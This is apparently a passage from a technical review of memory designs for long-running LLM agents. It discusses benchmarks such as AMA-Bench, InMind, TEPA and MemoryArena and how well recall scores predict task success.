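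Search also fails when nothing in the model's context prompts it to look. Suppose the invoice agent's user said at step 150 that nobody may change the config files in December, and compaction has since dropped that rule from the agent's context. At step 340, the agent may edit a config file without searching for the rule. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) tests memory designs on 100 scenarios in which the agent has to apply a remembered rule or pattern that the request never mentions. A system that extracts single facts did best at applying rules, and one that stores summaries of blocks of text did best at continuing patterns. The tests did not include an agent that searches its own log, but the problem is worse for one, since the rule reaches the model only if the model issues the right query.

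A third drawback is delay. In its later runs, ReFind took about 41 seconds and five model calls per question, compared with about 15 seconds and two calls when it could search only once. At 41 seconds per search, an agent that searched before each of 400 steps would spend around four and a half hours searching. A 41-second delay is acceptable for a user's occasional question about the past but not for a routine check before every action.

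The tests may also favour search. Sen and colleagues suggest that grep does well on LongMemEval because the answers are often exact dates, counts and names that appear word for word in the conversation. GrepMem's results fit this explanation, with large gains on exact values and almost none on AMA-Bench. A method that suits chats may also not suit logs. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) argues that most memory systems are tuned to one kind of history. ReFind, for example, skips any session it has already returned, so if a developer treated a 400-step run as one session, the first search would hide the rest of the log from later searches.

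### The raw log already has structure

The two sides of this argument are closer than they seem. ReFind relies on turn boundaries, session labels and dates that the chat program recorded. Fox and colleagues' log gives each entry a header with the action number, level, attempt and score. Kumar's SQL queries need a table, and a table has fields. To answer the lab question in one query, for example, an agent could use this:

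```
SELECT place FROM log
WHERE step = 2 + (SELECT step FROM log
                  WHERE event = 'visit' AND place = 'lab bench'
                  ORDER BY step LIMIT 1 OFFSET 1)
```

The inner query finds the second visit, at step 6, and the outer one returns the place at step 8. But the query works only if the log has columns for event and place, which are two of the fields in S3Mem's first records. A program can fill them in when the agent's tools report locations. Otherwise, a model has to work them out, either in advance for every step or each time a question needs them.

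So the disagreement is largely about when to add structure and who adds it. This disagreement matters little for fields a program can record as the agent acts. Fields that need interpretation are worth writing in advance only if enough later questions will use them. Kumar also ends up proposing both, with an unchangeable event log and a hierarchy of views derived from it.

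## Does better recall make an agent act better?

Nearly all the results so far come from questions about a finished history, but an agent needs its memory to choose its next action. Researchers test memory with questions mainly because it is faster. Zhao and colleagues timed both kinds of test in TextWorld, the text adventures from AMA-Bench's synthetic part. With the whole history in the prompt, the model took 1.4 seconds to answer a question and 2,176 seconds to play a game of 80 to 100 steps. A wrong answer is also easier to trace to the memory than a lost game, which may instead be due to poor planning.

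### One agent with six memories

One study tested whether a memory's score on questions predicts how well an agent performs with it. The study gave one Qwen3-32B agent six different memories in turn and had it play TextWorld games and work on Spider2, a set of database tasks. It also scored each memory on matching questions.

| Memory | TextWorld, games won | TextWorld, questions | Spider2, tasks solved | Spider2, questions |
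|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 51.5% | 40.4% | 26.2% | 57.4% |
| Whole history | 47.5% | 33.0% | 23.5% | 50.9% |
| Embedding retrieval | 37.5% | 13.9% | 21.4% | 45.4% |
| MemoryBank | 31.5% | 11.9% | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| Mem0 | 30.0% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| HippoRAG | 27.5% | 11.6% | 23.8% | 50.5% |

Across the six memory methods, the correlation between question scores and task success was 0.96 on TextWorld and 0.98 on Spider2, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. The methods ranked in the same order on both measures in TextWorld. In Spider2, only the whole history and HippoRAG swapped places.

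Six points are too few to establish much more than the direction of the correlation. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.96 from six points runs from about 0.67 to nearly 1. It also assumes the memories were sampled at random, but Zhao and colleagues chose these six and built one of them.

A high correlation also doesn't show how large the effect is. On Spider2, AMA-Agent's question score was 44.5 points higher than Mem0's, but the agent's success rate was only 10.6 points higher with it. On average, a question score ten points higher went with a success rate 7.4 points higher in TextWorld and 2.3 points higher in Spider2. Question scores therefore seem reliable for ranking memories, but they don't predict well how much an agent will gain from one. The comparison also didn't include an agent with no memory, so it doesn't show whether Mem0 helped at all.

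AMA-Agent's overall lead over using the whole history is small enough that chance could produce it, even with 400 games. A second table in the paper, which splits the games by difficulty, lists AMA-Agent at 50.5% instead of 51.5%. Compared with using the whole history, AMA-Agent was one point behind on easy games and six, three and four points ahead on medium, hard and very hard ones. Embedding retrieval fell from 68% on easy games to 8% on very hard ones, where MemoryBank's summaries (14%) and Mem0's facts (12%) did better.

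In one example, the agent has to make an antidote in a locked basement. A summary keeps that goal but drops what the agent must do first, so the agent repeats useless actions. AMA-Agent's graph keeps the prerequisites, so the agent gets the key and then unlocks the door. AMA-Bench's questions cover prerequisites like these, which is probably one reason they predict success so well here.

### Predicting what an action will do

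To choose an action well, an agent needs some idea of what will happen next. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) tested this kind of prediction in an artificial world of up to 1,000 linked states. The agent stores each move as a state, an action and the state that followed. A language model then predicts the next state from a few retrieved records.

Agents visit some states often and others rarely, so Song and Cai focused on errors in the less-visited half. They compared verbose and compact wordings of the records, and they compared an ordinary graph memory with their own controller, CTMC. CTMC ranks the records and gives the record at rank $r$ a share of the prompt proportional to $r^{-\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$ and ten records, the first gets 34% of the space and the tenth gets 3%. CTMC keeps the top records separate and merges the rest into a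 summary.

| Memory | Wording | Tokens per step | Wrong predictions, less-visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph memory | verbose | 170.7 | 93.2% |
| Graph memory | compact | 156.4 | 93.1% |
| CTMC | verbose | 200.3 | 85.6% |
| CTMC | compact | 155.7 | 80.5% |

Wording the retrieved records compactly mainly saved tokens. With CTMC it also seemed to reduce errors by five points, so Song and Cai replayed one fixed sequence of states with the same records in both wordings. The gap shrank to 0.04 points or less, and the model predicted equally well from either wording. The earlier gap arose because the wording had changed the agent's actions and therefore the states it encountered.

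How the prompt was divided mattered more. With the same number of tokens, the model was wrong on 80.5% of visits to the less-visited states with CTMC, 86.1% with equal shares and 91.7% with a reversed ranking, so errors were still common even with CTMC. On LongMemEval, CTMC used 24.5% fewer prompt tokens with about the same accuracy.

### Facts that the request doesn't mention

AMA-Bench's questions name their subject, but a task may depend on a fact that its wording gives no reason to look for. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark built from such cases. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the agent should warn the user or change the recipe.

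InMind has 125 tasks, and the link between fact and request in 113 of them comes from a public source, such as food-safety guidance. Li and colleagues put each fact into a long series of chats, and 38 more sessions followed before the test. They then measured four things:

- whether the system could state the fact when asked directly;
- whether the fact reached the model when the indirect request came;
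- whether the answer took the fact into account;
- whether the model used the fact correctly when it was already in the prompt.

These distinguish three problems: the system never stored a fact, it stored the fact but didn't retrieve it, or the model lacks background knowledge, such as that macarons contain almonds. The table shows five of the six memory systems, each using the stronger of two embedding models. GPT-5 mini both wrote and judged the answers.

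| Memory | Recalled when asked directly | Reached the model for the indirect request | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact already in the prompt | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Profile always in the prompt | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-MEM | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
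| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

Even these low scores may overstate how much the memory systems helped. With the weaker embedding model, plain search retrieved the fact in 0.8% of cases, yet 9.6% of the answers were right. A sensible answer about macarons may mention nuts even without the fact, so most of these systems probably did no better than a model with no memory.

The search fails because it selects text before the model sees the fact. The words "macaron recipe" and "allergic to tree nuts" have nothing in common, and connecting them takes the model's knowledge that macarons contain nuts. An agent that searches repeatedly can find the fact only if it searches for a nut allergy. A-RAG could take up to 15 steps and still applied the fact in only 7.2% of cases. It isn't clear that event units would help, since a record of the allergy and a request for macarons share no object, place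 or time, but Li and colleagues didn't test an event memory like S3Mem.

The always-visible profile is a text file of at most 200 lines that a model rewrites after each session. It did far better because the agent could compare every fact in it with every request. But MemoryOS also keeps a profile in the prompt, and the needed fact seldom got into it. A profile works only if the model writing it can identify which facts will matter later. Over years of use, 200 lines would also fill up.

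InMind shows how badly search fails in these cases but not how common they are. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were too similar. They also didn't penalise unnecessary warnings, which a permanent profile might encourage.

### Records that are no longer true

Retrieving the right record can also do harm if the world has changed since the agent wrote it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with runs of 160 tasks in which an agent has to choose the right tool. Halfway through each run, the right tool changes without notice and the old one stops working. One version is a simulation and the other runs real code on files. A third test, from MemoryAgentBench, consists of questions about facts that later statements replace.

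| Memory | Simulated, after the change | Real files, after the change | Replaced facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | – |
| Keeps everything active | 21.0% | 20.3% | 58.3% |
| Newest record wins | 21.0% | 20.3% | 89.0% |
| Clears memory after failures | 79.6% | 77.1% | 58.0% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% |

After the change, an agent that kept every record active did worse than one with no memory, because it followed an outdated record that pointed to the wrong tool. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the agent sees the outdated record, $\eta$ the chance that it follows that record after seeing it, and $b$ the benefit of the records that are still true. Memory does more harm than good when $\xi\eta > b$.

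Using time fields to pick the newest record didn't solve this in the tool tests, because this method stored only successes. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it never wrote a newer record. In the third test, which stated the new facts outright, picking the newest record worked as well as TEPA. A time field is therefore useful only if the memory also records evidence that something has changed, including failed attempts. An event log normally contains failed attempts, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a model would draw the right conclusion from them.

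TEPA retires a record when the evidence turns against it. Each record has a key, such as the type of task and input, and a value, such as the tool that worked. TEPA counts the successes $s$ and failures $f$ and estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a record with ten successes would need 25 failures before it was retired. TEPA also retires a record if it has at least three recent uses and fewer than 34% of them succeeded. It removes retired records from search but keeps them in an archive, where they can still be used to answer questions about the past.

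With retirement switched off, success after the change fell from 95.0% to 21.1%, so retirement accounts for nearly all of the gain in the tool tests. But those tests suit retirement unusually well, because deterministic programs replaced the language model and TEPA received an exact key for every record. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the keys, TEPA's score fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In a separate test with changing user preferences, the best version of TEPA scored 91.0% overall, no better than an agent without memory. It scored 4% on questions that combine several facts, compared with 8% for keeping everything, and 0% on a history of 262,000 tokens, compared with 35% for keeping everything.

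Provenance pointers don't remove the problem, because the agent has to follow them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models six inherited memories and a limited budget for checking sources. One memory stated a rule that a newer record had withdrawn. The models often relied on the old rule without following its pointer. Better methods for choosing which memories to check restored correct decisions.

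### Tasks that build on earlier sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in longer jobs. Each of its 701 tasks is a chain of subtasks, about seven on average. Each subtask is a separate session, and the agent keeps only what its memory carries forward from one session to the next. For example, an agent buys six products that have to work together, or plans a trip for a group whose members join one at a time and refer to each other's bookings. Other tasks are web searches that add conditions at each stage, and proofs in mathematics and physics that depend on earlier results.

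The table shows some of the results for GPT-5 mini. The agent almost never completed a whole shopping or travel task, so those columns show partial-credit scores.

| Memory | Shopping, subtasks done | Travel, constraints met | Web search, tasks solved | Mathematics, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 58% | 52% | 6% | 21% |
| Embedding search | 55% | 50% | 23% | 25% |
| BM25 | 56% | 45% | 28% | 18% |
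| Mem0 | 45% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| ReasoningBank | 27% | 0% | 10% | 13% |

Giving the agent its whole history worked best on shopping and travel tasks, where the history averages about 41,000 tokens. Searching the original text worked much better on web tasks, where the history averages 122,000 tokens. The pattern was stronger when He and colleagues replaced the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new agent met 89% of the travel constraints with the whole history and 15% with Letta, the successor to MemGPT. On web search, it solved 6% of tasks with the whole history and 35% with MemoRAG, which retrieves original passages.

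One failure illustrates the evidence-chain problem. The agent had bought a compact soundbar and now needed a wall mount for a television. Under the shop's rules, a compact soundbar needs an articulating mount, not a low-profile one. BM25 retrieved these rules but not the record of the purchase, so the agent bought a low-profile mount. With the whole history in the prompt, it chose correctly.

Memory explains only part of the low scores, however. He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to reach them, in addition to the history. Success rose from 1% to about 3% on shopping, from 0% to 5% on travel, from 6% to 11% on web search and from 26% to 42% on mathematics. Most failures therefore came from reasoning or planning. The 11% on web search is lower than BM25's 28%, which may mean that correct notes help less than removing a very long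 history from the prompt.

A weak agent can do so poorly that its scores don't show differences between memory methods. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with the small Qwen3-8B, every method met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints. Today's best models are far stronger than any agent in these tests, so the success rates are probably out of date. Memory could have a larger or smaller effect on these newer models.

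### Events or lessons for later tasks

An agent starting a new job may get more from a general lesson, such as "check that a payment method is set up before checkout", than from particular facts about its past. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, a study from IBM Research, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had a model write such tips from finished trajectories. Strategy tips come from clean successes, recovery tips from errors the agent overcame, and optimization tips from successes that took too many steps. For example, if an agent emptied a shopping cart one item at a time, the model would write a tip to use the single command that empties it.

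The program removes names and other details from the tips, groups similar ones and merges duplicates. It then adds the most relevant tips to the agent's prompt before a new task. Fang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, email and payments. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes all its variants, usually three.

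| Tips in the prompt | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| For parts of a task, chosen by a model | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| For parts of a task, chosen by embeddings | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| For whole tasks, chosen by embeddings | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| For whole tasks, three closest past tasks only | 66.7% | 48.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 tasks and 56 scenarios. The second row would then be a gain of eight scenarios and six tasks, though the task gain could be luck. On the hardest scenarios, the agent's score rose from 4 of 21 to 10 of 21. These results suggest that tips mainly make an agent more consistent.

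Fang and colleagues attribute the low score in the last row to the agent not receiving useful tips. Missing tips can't explain why it scored lower than the agent with no tips. The difference is only five tasks, so it may be due to chance, but the agent may also have followed tips that didn't suit the job. Tips can also become outdated, as the records of the old tool did in the TEPA tests.

ReasoningBank, which stores lessons distilled from past attempts, had the lowest scores in the table above on MemoryArena's shopping, travel and mathematics tasks. This is unsurprising, because a general lesson about shopping doesn't record which soundbar the agent bought. In AppWorld, by contrast, new tasks use the same apps and steps as old ones, so lessons about how to do a task still apply when the details change.

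None of these studies gave one agent both event records and lessons on the same tasks. Fang and colleagues compared their tips only with no memory, so showing the agent a similar past trajectory might have worked just as well. They store the source trajectories' identifiers with each tip, so an agent could follow the tip and open the original events when it needs a detail. A developer could also check whether a failing tip was based on good evidence.
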